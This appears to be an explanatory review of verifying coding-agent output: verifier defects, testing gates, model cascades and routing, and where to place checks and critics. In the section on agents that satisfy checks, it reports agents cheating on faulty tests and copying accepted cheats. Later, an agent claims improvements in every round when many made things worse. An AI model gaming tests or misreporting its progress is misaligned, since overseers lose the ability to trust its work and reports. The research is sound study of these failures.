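In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that blaming an agent for a failed check can be badly mistaken. They built 23 tasks in which agents either revive scientific software that no longer runs or write a basic version of an industrial program, such as a circuit simulator, from its specification. Hidden verifiers compared the results with the original software, established tools or reference programs.

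While building and auditing these verifiers, the researchers found 28 defects, of which 24 made a verifier reject correct work and two made one accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The counts don't show how many pieces of work each defect affected, so they are not error rates. Defects that let wrong work through may also be undercounted, because people have less reason to investigate a pass.

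Some agents failed because the tests required more accuracy than the method in their specification could achieve. The reference programs met every threshold, but when the researchers solved each case by the specified method, four thresholds proved too tight.

The researchers found other defects because different models failed in exactly the same way. In one task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which used a scale factor missing from the specification. In another, three models agreed on a log that differed from the reference by one step, because the reference program was wrong. The researchers had used that program to generate the expected answers, so checking its output against them could not have revealed the error.

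Agreement between models is a reason to investigate a check, but it doesn't prove the check is wrong. Four programs once agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The shape's outline crossed itself. The code that generated the answers had repaired the shape before measuring it, and the code that graded them had not.

More reasoning can also expose a defect in a test. Claude Opus 5 wrote a drawing program at five levels of reasoning effort and scored 29 out of 31 every time. Defects in the verifier caused both lost points, and all five programs scored 31 after the researchers fixed the verifier. If extra effort leaves exactly the same failures, a controller should have someone inspect the check before escalating.

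Two defects let wrong work pass. The first was a pass mark of 90%, which meant a circuit-design program could get full marks with 12 correct designs out of 13, even when the verifier had proved the last one wrong. The second was that a test of fluid simulation relied on a measurement the submitted program reported about itself. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass, and Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim based on that task. A verifier should calculate such measurements from the work itself.

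### Agents that satisfy the check but not the task

An agent may pass a check without doing the task, and other agents can copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed and agents could pass only in ways the instructions forbade. Among agents who saw in a shared record that the controller had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

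Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, the experiments show how cheating spreads better than how often it starts.

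A controller could keep rejected work out of the records that other agents read. It should also let agents report that a test looks wrong, so that an honest agent has an alternative to failing repeatedly. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but they worked less well after the record showed that a cheat had been accepted.

### How to test a gate before trusting it

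A new gate is best tested first on work known to be correct, which can expose faults in the gate. In *Veritas* (2026), the known good solutions to 22 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, failed the tasks' own tests in the researchers' environment, and another ten produced no verdict.

*VerifierBench* tested verifiers that agents wrote themselves. Across 19 models, these verifiers passed between 21% and 70% of correct work and rejected between 79% and 96% of wrong work. In records from nine of the models, at least 88% of the false rejects came from verifiers that rejected everything. Running each of those verifiers on a single correct solution would have exposed the fault.

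Testing a gate with one good solution isn't enough, though, because the gate may accept only that solution. Every SWE-Gym task had a reference fix that passed its tests, but for 55% of the tasks Zhang and colleagues judged, the tests rejected other reasonable fixes. *VerifierBench* therefore tries correct solutions that use a different format, implementation or sequence of actions. One generated verifier for a banking task omitted a permitted read-only query from its list of allowed tools and rejected all nine correct solutions.

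Dan and colleagues used people for this step. After one engineer revised a task's instructions, a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference patch, wrote a solution from the new text. The revision went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. A team can check an important gate the same way by asking a colleague to complete one task from the instructions alone.

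The gate must also reject bad work, starting with the unmodified code. Dan and colleagues confirmed that an empty patch failed all 642 of their revised tasks. A developer can also break a correct solution in several ways and see which faults the tests catch. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, the original tests caught 61% of 1,688 deliberately wrong solutions. Increasing the number of tests from 1,480 to 2,234 raised this to 96%.

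Agent-written tests especially need this check. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents a program's specification and asked for a test suite. The strongest agent's suites caught just over half of the faulty programs that each violated one requirement. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes email. The test used only messages that the function should ignore, so it still passed when the function did nothing. Testing whether the function marks an unread message as read would have caught the fault.

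Showing that a gate's false accept rate f is low takes many wrong patches. The gate rejects all of n independent wrong patches with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 10%, this probability is about 5% for 29 patches, so a developer whose gate rejects 29 out of 29 can be roughly 95% confident that f is below 10%. The agent that was right 20% of the time needed an f of at most 1.25% for a precision of 0.95. Showing that at the same confidence would take about 240 wrong patches, all rejected. The patches should be a random sample of the agent's own mistakes, since deliberately planted faults may be easier to catch.

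A developer should also confirm that the tests ran. *VerifierBench* excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. The benchmark also runs each verifier twice on the same work from the same starting state to check that the verdict doesn't change. It then removes or weakens one of the verifier's conditions at a time. If no verdict changes, the examples of good and bad work don't test that condition.

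Tests added to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, then found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the reference patch. In the audit of 877 passing patches, 260 behaved differently from the human-written reference patch on automatically generated inputs. The auditors inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference from the reference patch is therefore a reason to check the requirement before writing a new test.

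Some tests should stay hidden from the agent until it has finished. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches for 449 tasks and received feedback from generated tests. At first, 229 patches passed these tests, but 50 of them failed a separate hidden evaluation. After the model revised its patches using the feedback, 251 passed the generated tests, but 64 of those failed the hidden evaluation. The revisions added a net eight correct patches and 14 wrong ones, so the visible tests made the improvement look much larger than it was. Once a hidden test's result goes back to the agent, the controller should treat that test as visible.

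Finally, the developer has to measure the error rates again when the model or the kind of work changes. Wu and colleagues cite a study that tried nine methods of checking patches on 1,988 patches from a repair tool that the methods had not been designed for. Methods based on similarity or machine learning became less accurate, and methods that ran the code rejected some complicated but correct patches. The developer can keep the known good and bad solutions as a permanent test set for the gate, add every confirmed false accept and false reject to it, and have people label a fresh sample of passes and rejections each time the model changes.

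## When to pass a task to a stronger model

When an agent's work fails its check, the controller can give the task to a stronger model. This usually costs several times as much, and the stronger model may fail too. The controller can also use the stronger model from the start.

Research on model selection distinguishes routers from cascades. A router chooses a model from the request alone and keeps to that choice. A cascade runs a cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls a more expensive model only if the answer isn't good enough. "Routing" in this sense is narrower than the controller's routing decision, which also includes retrying, going back a stage and abstaining.

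### Weighing quality against cost

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, derived one rule for both methods. The controller estimates the quality and cost of each option and chooses the one with the highest value of

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

Quality can be the probability of a correct answer, and cost can be money or time. The number λ is how much quality the developer would give up to save one unit of cost, so a higher λ favours cheaper models. The developer uses past tasks to find the λ that makes average spending match the budget. If the estimates are accurate, no other way of choosing one model per task gives better average quality for the same money.

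A cascade applies the rule again after each answer, either stopping with the answer it has or running more models and adding their costs. In one of the paper's examples, a cheap model starts with an estimated quality of 0.5 and a stronger one with 0.8. The cheap model then returns a very long answer with only 30% confidence. The quality estimates fall to 0.3 and 0.6, presumably because the task now looks harder for both models, and the estimated costs rise to 1 and 2. If λ is 0.1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 and continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, so the cascade runs the stronger model. If λ is 1, the cascade stops because the added cost outweighs the gain in quality.

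### A worked example

Suppose the agent from the earlier calculations, which is right 60% of the time, is the cheap model in a cascade and costs 1 unit per task. The test suite is the same (τ = 0.95 and f = 0.10). Rejected tasks go to a strong model that costs 10 units per task and gets 70% of them right.

Out of 1,000 tasks, 570 correct results and 40 wrong ones pass. The remaining 390 tasks go to the strong model, which solves 273 of them. The cascade therefore returns 843 correct results, an accuracy of about 84%. The cheap model costs 1,000 units and the strong one 3,900, or 4.9 units per task. In general, if s is the probability that the cheap model's work passes, q is the share of rejected tasks that the strong model solves, and c₁ and c₂ are the two costs, then

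accuracy = τp + (1 − s)q

cost = c₁ + (1 − s)c₂

The cascade costs less than always calling the strong model if s, the cheap model's pass rate, is greater than c₁/c₂. Here s is 61% and c₁/c₂ is 10%. If the cheap model cost 5 units instead, s would have to be greater than 50%.

The cascade and the strong model alone differ only on the 610 tasks where the cheap model's work passed the check. The cascade is right on 93.4% of these, which is the precision of a pass. If the strong model were right on 97% of them, using it for every task would raise overall accuracy to 86.5% and double the cost.

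The 84% also applies only if the controller returns whatever the strong model produces, including 117 wrong answers. If the strong model's work goes through the same test suite, and the error rates stay the same, the cascade returns 52 wrong results instead of 157. It also returns 829 correct results and abstains on the other 119 tasks. The actual number of wrong results would probably be higher than 52, because a stronger model's mistakes are often harder for tests to catch.

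### Why the check has to add information

A cascade runs the cheap model even on tasks that the strong model then has to redo. If the check passed a random 61% of answers, the cascade would still cost 4.9 units per task. A router that sent a random 61% of tasks to the cheap model and the rest straight to the strong one would be just as accurate on average, for 4.5 units. The difference is the cost of the cheap answers to the other 39% of tasks, which the cascade would discard without any evidence that they were wrong.

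At the other extreme, a router that predicted perfectly which tasks the cheap model can solve would cost 4.6 units per task and never return a wrong answer from that model. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that cascades are worthwhile only when the estimate made after an answer is considerably better than the one made before it. Tests can meet this condition because they run the patch, while a router has only the description of the bug.

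A router can also outperform a cascade. In another of their experiments, some models specialized in mathematics and others in programming. The router was given the benchmark each question came from, so it could choose a suitable model before any model answered. Its average accuracy across budgets was about 58%, compared with 49% for their best cascade, which had no reliable way to check answers.

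### What happens when the check gets worse

A higher false accept rate makes the cascade less accurate but cheaper, because fewer tasks reach the strong model. The table changes only f, on the assumption that the strong model still solves 70% of the tasks it receives.

| False accept rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted from the cheap model | Cost per task | Cost per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
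| 0 | 87.1% | 0% | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.3% | 4% | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.30 | 78.7% | 12% | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.50 | 73.1% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.5 |

Even the cost per correct result falls as the check gets worse, so a developer who tracked only costs could think the cheap model had improved when in fact the test suite had got worse.

### What happens when both models fail on the same tasks

Suppose instead that the strong model solves only 30% of the rejected tasks. The cascade still costs 4.9 units, but its accuracy falls from 84.3% to 68.7%. Each additional correct result costs 33 units instead of 14.

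If an abstention is worth nothing, escalation is worthwhile when q, the share of rejected tasks the strong model solves, is greater than 10λ. With λ at 0.05, the threshold is 50%, so the controller should run the strong model if it solves 70% of rejected tasks. If it solves only 30%, the controller should abstain or hand the task to a person. This comparison leaves out the harm from the strong model's wrong answers, which would raise the required success rate.

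A rejection is evidence that the cheap model's work is wrong, but to decide whether to pass the task on, the controller also needs an estimate of whether the next model will do better.

### An experiment with a perfect check

Dekoninck and colleagues showed how much this second estimate matters. They took the recorded results of ten agents from 2024 on SWE-bench Verified and measured each agent's resource use as the seconds it spent on an issue. Before an agent ran, a simple statistical model predicted its success from the issue's length and repository. After the agent ran, the cascade received the results of the benchmark's own tests.

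The same tests decided whether to accept a patch and graded it, so within the experiment the check had, by definition, a true accept rate of 1 and a false accept rate of 0. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against cost, which is roughly the average percentage of issues solved across budgets.

| Method | Ten agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing agents without looking at the issue | 40.5 | 38.6 |
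| Router | 40.5 | 39.4 |
| Cascade with a fixed pass mark | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Cascade using the rule above | 53.2 | 50.9 |
| Cascade that can also choose which agent runs next | 54.2 | 51.0 |

The router was little or no better than mixing agents blindly, because an issue's length and repository are weak predictors of which agent will fix it. Checking the patch helped far more. Choosing the next agent freely, instead of following a fixed order, did not clearly improve results.

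The cascade with a fixed pass mark did badly with ten agents, even though it had the same perfect check. Because the check returned only pass or fail, the cascade could either accept the first patch regardless or pass every failure to the next agent until one succeeded or none remained. With the second option, an issue that no agent could fix incurred the cost of running all ten. The better cascade also estimated whether later agents were likely to succeed, so it could stop when they weren't.

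The experiment gives an upper limit on the benefit, because a working agent doesn't have the tests that will grade it. The paper justifies its assumption by arguing that writing a test that reproduces a bug is often easier than fixing the bug. This is true of many bugs, but the tests a cascade writes for itself will sometimes be wrong, so its gains would be smaller.

### How often models fail together

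Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the share of questions, β, that every available model gets wrong. No router, vote or cascade that returns one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. All 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, so β was 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models fail together predicted only about 2%. On programming tasks graded by running the code, β was 7.9%. The counts are small, and the true share for the mathematics problems could be from 3% to 8%.

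Even when a perfect choice of model would improve accuracy, a router may not be able to achieve much of that gain. On a mixture of easier questions, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% correctly, and choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, and the best achieved only 9% of the possible gain. One of them, a language model given each question and a description of every model's strengths, chose the same model every time. The question apparently contains little information about which model will answer correctly when the best models disagree.

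Software tasks seem to follow the same pattern. *Scrouting* (2026) examined published results on three software benchmarks and found that a stronger model mostly solves the tasks a weaker one does, plus some others. No learned router reliably beat always calling the strongest model. A better aim is to save money on tasks where a cheaper model is enough. The paper's own system first has a model search the repository, then uses that model's internal state to help choose which model will write the fix. It solved 159 of 266 tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while the best single model solved 158 at $1.27 each.

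*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes when they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. If two stronger models cost about the same and are equally good, the controller should probably pass the task to the one that doesn't share a developer with the first model.

### Whether a third model helps

A developer with many models might build a cascade of three, four or five. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested such cascades using eight models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, factual questions, mathematics and programming. For each budget, Bouchard used half of the questions to search exhaustively for the best models and pass marks, then tested the result on the other half.

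Cascades of two models improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest. This is partly because longer cascades have more settings to tune and so overfit more. But even when cascades were tuned and tested on the same questions, which removes this disadvantage, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

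These cascades used confidence scores instead of objective gates such as running a program or looking up a record. Five of the nine scores came from the probabilities a model assigned to the words in its answer, and the other four came from small statistical models trained to predict either correctness or the benefit of escalating.

But Bouchard's explanation does apply to gates. Escalation helps only if the current model is wrong and a later one is right. A score can be low because this answer is wrong, or because the question is hard for every model. In the second case, the cascade escalates many questions that later models also get wrong.

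Bouchard derived a formula for this. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, and let AUROC be the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. A score's ability to separate right from wrong answers is

Γ = π(1 − π)(AUROC − ½)

In a two-model cascade, the benefit of escalating low-scoring questions instead of random ones, averaged over all escalation rates, is Γ for the first model's answers minus Γ for the second model's answers. Both are calculated using the first model's score. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 80%. If the score has an AUROC of 0.9 for the first model and 0.7 for the second, the benefit is 0.096 − 0.032, or 6.4 percentage points. If the AUROC is 0.9 for both models, the benefit falls to 3.2 points. A developer who measured the AUROC only for the first model would miss this difference, because it is 0.9 in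 both cases.

Bouchard also simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9. Some of these scores depended only on whether the current model was right, and others also depended heavily on how many of the other models failed on the question. The values in the table are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain from a third model, score reflects own correctness | Gain from a third model, score also reflects shared difficulty | Benefit over random escalation, own correctness | Benefit over random escalation, shared difficulty |
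|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.81 | −0.15 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | +1.07 | −0.04 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| MATH (mathematics) | +0.44 | −0.05 | 3.9 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +0.57 | −0.08 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.07 | −0.03 | 5.3 | −0.1 |

On three benchmarks, escalating tasks based on scores that reflected difficulty shared by both models worked worse than escalating at random, although these scores were as good as the others at detecting the first model's mistakes.

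A good test suite may do better than the confidence scores in Bouchard's main experiment. If ties count as half, a pass or fail verdict has an AUROC of (1 + τ − f)/2, which is 0.925 for the test suite in the worked example. The real confidence scores had AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.80. A test also examines a particular patch, so its verdict should depend less directly on how hard the task is for other models. But even with the simulated scores, adding a third model gained only about one point, and nothing on the programming benchmark. A developer should probably start with two models and add a third only if it improves results on tasks set aside for testing.

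### Learning when to stop

The methods so far first estimate quality and then use the estimate to decide. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLCascadeRouter*, argue that a more accurate estimate can lead to a worse decision. Suppose continuing is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. An estimator that puts continuing at −0.10 and stopping at 0 has a smaller squared error than one that puts them at 0.25 and 0.15. But the first estimator makes the cascade stop, while the second correctly makes it continue.

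Their system therefore uses reinforcement learning to learn whether to stop after each answer or call a model it hasn't used yet, up to three calls in total. During training, the reward combines the benchmark's score for the answer with the money spent. In use, the system runs no check and decides from the question, the latest answer, the models already called and the cost so far.

The test covered ten benchmarks and 13 models. Cost is the total for all test questions, in the benchmark's units.

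| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 65.12 | 124.81 |
| Avengers-Pro, the best competing router | 67.84 | 135.65 |
| RLCascadeRouter, set to maximize the score | 68.81 | 180.22 |
| The same system, stopping at a quality threshold | 67.70 | 135.76 |
| RLCascadeRouter at a cheaper setting | 67.29 | 85.41 |

The highest-scoring setting beats the best competing router by about one point but costs a third more. The cheaper setting is more convincing because it beats GPT-5 by about two points and costs 32% less. Avengers-Pro needed 107.88 units for nearly the same score. Learning when to stop added 1.1 points over a quality threshold but also cost a third more, so that comparison doesn't establish that the learned rule is more efficient.

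The system would probably help less in an agent with objective checks, for two reasons. First, its inputs include which benchmark each question comes from, and ordinary requests carry no such label. Second, it scored 36% on SWE-bench, the same as Avengers-Pro and the best single model, so its improvement came from other tasks. Huang and colleagues didn't test a version that could see the results of running the code.

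### When the models write their own tests

Many coding tasks arrive without tests. In *Model Cascading for Code*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built an early cascade in which each model wrote several tests along with several solutions. The controller ran all of the model's solutions against all of its test lines. A solution scored higher if it passed more lines, and if other solutions passed those lines too. The controller accepted the best solution if its score reached a set fraction of the maximum. Otherwise, the next larger model started from scratch. The controller accepted the largest model's best solution regardless of its score.

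On one problem in the paper, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote three solutions and six test lines. The cascade required nine of the 18 combinations to pass, and none did. A 13-billion-parameter model then wrote one solution and two test lines. The solution passed both, so the cascade never called the 34-billion-parameter model.

The reported saving was 26% on average and 70% at best, compared with randomly chosen settings for a single model at the same accuracy, which is an easy baseline to beat. With one family of models on one benchmark, the cascade cost 1.6% more. That family's smallest model solved only 3.9% of the benchmark's problems and often wrote a wrong solution along with wrong tests that the solution passed. The paper recommends leaving out any model that solves less than 10% of the tasks. All these models are now very old, and the design is mainly of historical interest.

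A model's own tests are a weaker check than the project's tests, because the model can misread the request in the same way when it writes the tests and the solution. The project's tests record what people wanted before the agent began. *Model Cascading for Code* treated agreement among a model's solutions as a sign of a good test, but solutions from one model can agree because they share a mistake.

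*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model wrote tests after seeing faulty code, it often copied the fault into the tests, which then detected significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. A controller can reduce the problem by asking for the tests first, or by having a separate session write them from the request alone. A separate session doesn't help if the request is ambiguous and both sessions misread it in the same way.

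Agents' tests may also check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files in public projects. Banik classified the code automatically and found that 80.2% of the changes contained only a weak explicit check of the result or none. Such a test can still reveal a crash, but it will pass a program that runs and returns the wrong number.

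*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows how weak a signal a pass can then be. Agents worked through chains of 20 requests and ran tests before almost every submission. The failure rate on each request's hidden tests was 8.6% for all submissions and 8.3% for those that followed a passing test run. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that the work was correct by only about 1.04, compared with 9.5 for the test suite in the worked example. A cascade that used this signal to decide when to escalate would do hardly better than one that escalated at random.

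### Other signals for escalating

Hardware design offers more checks that the model doesn't write. Abdollahi, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *HDLFORGE*, built a cascade for Verilog, a language that describes circuits. After each attempt by a small model, the controller combines five signals into one score:

- whether the code compiles
- how many warnings an automatic code checker gives
- how closely the circuit's outputs match the expected ones in a short simulation
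- whether the failure is in the same place as last time
- how many attempts remain

The weights come from 200 training tasks and are meant to predict whether the small model will eventually succeed. The controller passes the task to a large model if the score falls below a threshold or after five attempts. The score lets the controller choose between retrying and escalating, which it couldn't do from a single pass or fail verdict. The large model also receives a summary of the failures and the small tests collected so far.

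The version that started with a 7-billion-parameter model solved 91.2% and 91.8% of tasks on two benchmarks and roughly halved the median waiting time. But the loop ran the benchmark's official tests and kept repairing the code until it passed, so these figures, like those from SWE-bench above, depend on having the grading tests available during the work.

A time limit is an even simpler signal. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 466 software issues. A model with 30 billion parameters tried each issue first, and a related model with 355 billion took over if the first failed or ran out of time. The small model usually finished quickly on issues it could solve. The cascade used 16.4% less computing time than running the large model on everything, with no loss of accuracy. A router given human estimates of each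 issue's difficulty saved 17.9%, so having those estimates would have added little.

These savings come from combining recorded runs. The large model started each escalated issue from scratch, so users would wait longer on hard issues, though this matters less when an agent works in the background. A time limit also can't detect a wrong patch that the small model finishes quickly, so the controller still needs a test for patches finished within the limit.

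The controller can also decide before the cheap model has finished. In *SWE-Router* (2026), a weak model explores the repository for a few turns, and a trained predictor then uses those turns to estimate the chance that it will solve the task. If the estimate is too low, a stronger model takes over. This costs less than a full failed attempt and uses information that isn't in the request, but it is still a prediction, made before any patch has been tested.

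Savings reported for such systems are hard to compare. *TurnCost* (2026) notes that the largest generally come from tasks of 4 to 12 steps, often outside software. The reported saving for one router on tasks of this length was 71.8%. A coding agent takes many more steps and reprocesses a growing transcript at each one, so the price of reading input matters much more. A developer should measure the cost of whole tasks on the agent's own work, including failed attempts by the cheaper model, the checks, and anything the stronger model has to reread when it takes over.

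## When to check during a task, and who should check

Checks use time and money too, so a controller has to choose when to run them. The prompt to check can come before the agent starts work, during the work, or when the agent tries to finish. The controller can also have a second model do the checking.

### Seventeen designs compared

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 methods of organizing checks. Seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.7-Code, each attempted about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, trying every task three times with each method. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

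The designs form four layers:

- **Initial instructions** (two designs). Before the agent starts, the controller asks it to run its work the way a user would, read the output and fix any faults.
- **Reminders** (three designs). After each edit, or every third turn, the controller asks the agent to run what it has changed, up to four times per task.
- **Completion gates** (eight designs). When the agent tries to finish, the controller sends it back once to check its work or continue.
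- **Independent review** (four designs). A second model, the critic, starts in a fresh context with the task and the agent's changes. It runs its own tests in the agent's workspace but may not modify the work. If it objects, the agent receives its findings and revises.

The table shows the range of average results in each layer. Accuracy is the change in percentage points, and cost is a multiple of the cost without added checking.

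| Layer | Terminal-Bench accuracy | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench accuracy | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 if the gate rejects the work | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 if the gate rejects the work |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

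Independent review has the best combination of accuracy and cost. Reminders to test are also good value, since they sometimes reduced the total cost. Without them, agents rarely tested as they worked. On Terminal-Bench, a recognizable check followed only 6–14% of edits before the next edit or the end of the run.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Kimi-K2.7-Code did worse with six of the eight completion gates on Terminal-Bench, while MiniMax-M2.5 did better with all eight on SWE-bench. For a single model, one extra success in about 90 runs changes the result by roughly one percentage point, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

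Zhang and colleagues also built 18 visual tasks, such as a playable tower-defence game and a 3D lamp configurator. Human raters compared each result with one made without added checking, and did not know which was which. Each checking design's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The four review designs scored 13.2 to 23.8 points, the one completion gate tested scored 2.7, and the instructions and the reminders each scored −3.2. But much of the benefit of review came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 71 to 92 points with review. The other six models averaged only about 4 to 13 points.

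### What the completion gates tested

No program checks the work at these completion gates, so they are not gates in the sense used so far. Each one sends the agent a message and then accepts the work the next time the agent stops, whatever it did in between. Some messages are requests to reread the changes or run them. The strictest message includes the claim that an automated verification pass has found the task incomplete, although no such pass took place.

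The weak result for completion gates is therefore evidence about self-checking. It doesn't apply to a test suite whose result the controller enforces, such as the one Spotify runs before opening a pull request, because none of the 17 designs included such a test suite.

The false rejection still raised average accuracy, probably because agents often stop too early. The typical agent took 12 to 19 more steps on Terminal-Bench after the false rejection, compared with four to six after a message that only asked it to inspect its changes. But a message that rejects everything carries no information about the work, so the agent reopens correct work as readily as wrong work.

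Timing also mattered. Many runs never reached an ordinary completion gate, which applies only once the agent stops. When the controller also sent the false rejection to any agent still working after 80% of its time, the average gain on Terminal-Bench rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points.

A critic is cheaper partly because the agent resumes work only if the critic objects. The critic in the study, Qwen3.7-Plus, also costs less than a quarter as much per token as the two most expensive Qwen models it reviewed. Giving it the agent's full history raised its cost by 29–43% without consistently improving results, so Zhang and colleagues recommend showing it only the task and the changes.

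More review helped further, but the effect varied by model. On Terminal-Bench, one review by one critic gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per run. Four successive rounds gave 66.1% at $0.77, and four critics reviewing the same version gave 65.8% at $0.62. Four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent revises only once, using all the findings. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

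### A check that exposed a fault and one that caused one

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that it produces identical data files. Qwen3.7-Max tested valid and invalid transactions, found no differences and declared the work finished. The critic then ran both programs on a transaction that took an account balance below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign, but the COBOL program stored the balance in a field that has no sign, so the Python file was one byte too long. The agent reproduced the difference, corrected the number format and passed the benchmark's tests. The same model failed the task in a run without a critic.

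The critic was useful here because it had a reference program to run. Its objection came with an input that anyone could try again.

In another task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a Git server that publishes two branches as web pages with specified text. It reported that the server worked. The controller then asked it to check again by using the server as a real user would, so it added test text to both pages and pushed the changes. It left the test text in place, and the final tests failed. In a run without this request, the same model restored the required text before finishing and passed.

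A controller can prevent this kind of damage by running extra checks on a copy of the work, or by saving the finished state before the checks and restoring it afterwards. The critics had instructions to observe the work without changing it and to keep their own test files in a temporary folder.

### Why self-review adds little

The comparison doesn't show why critics did better, because they differed from the agents in several ways. The critics were always a different model, started in a fresh context, and had detailed instructions to run tests and distrust the agent's claims. Other research helps separate these explanations.

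In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside feedback. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two reviews and was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

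Huang and colleagues found out why earlier papers had reported improvements from self-correction. Those experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model never had the chance to change an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. The model's reviews could be identical with or without the help, since the only difference was an outside check that decided when to stop.

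These models are now obsolete, and newer ones check their work while they reason. The benefit of another look after they have settled on an answer still seems small:

- *First Try Matters* (2025) found that once a reasoning model proposes an answer, its later reflections mostly confirm it and rarely correct it.
- *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checks that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, perform after answering. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three correct ones to wrong ones. Prompts that asked for a more specific kind of reflection could rescue some failed corrections.
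- *FoE* (2026) distinguished real corrections from fake ones and from refusals to correct. While a model was working on its first solution, 67.1% of its responses to an error were real corrections. In later solutions, 95.3% were fake corrections or refusals.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They measured the benefit of a verifier as the share of passed answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. This benefit was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different family of models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to pass their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to pass wrong answers from other families.

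Part of the reason may be that the model has already done the useful checking. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking themselves in 96% of their solutions, so a separate review had less left to find. Another reason is that the writer and the reviewer share mistakes, which a fresh session doesn't remove. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, a verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself.

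Letting an agent approve its own work can also do lasting damage when each round builds on the last. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but measurements showed no improvement or a decline in 56% of them. A gate that relied on the agent's own verdict accepted every round, and the work ended 19% below its best state.

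### How the same model can still be a useful checker

A model can usefully check its own work if the controller gives it new evidence. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to do the work and to verify it on long office tasks, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. The model attempts each task ten times. One session then looks for source data to settle the points on which the attempts differ, and a separate session looks for evidence against the points on which they all agree. A third session reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and revises it.

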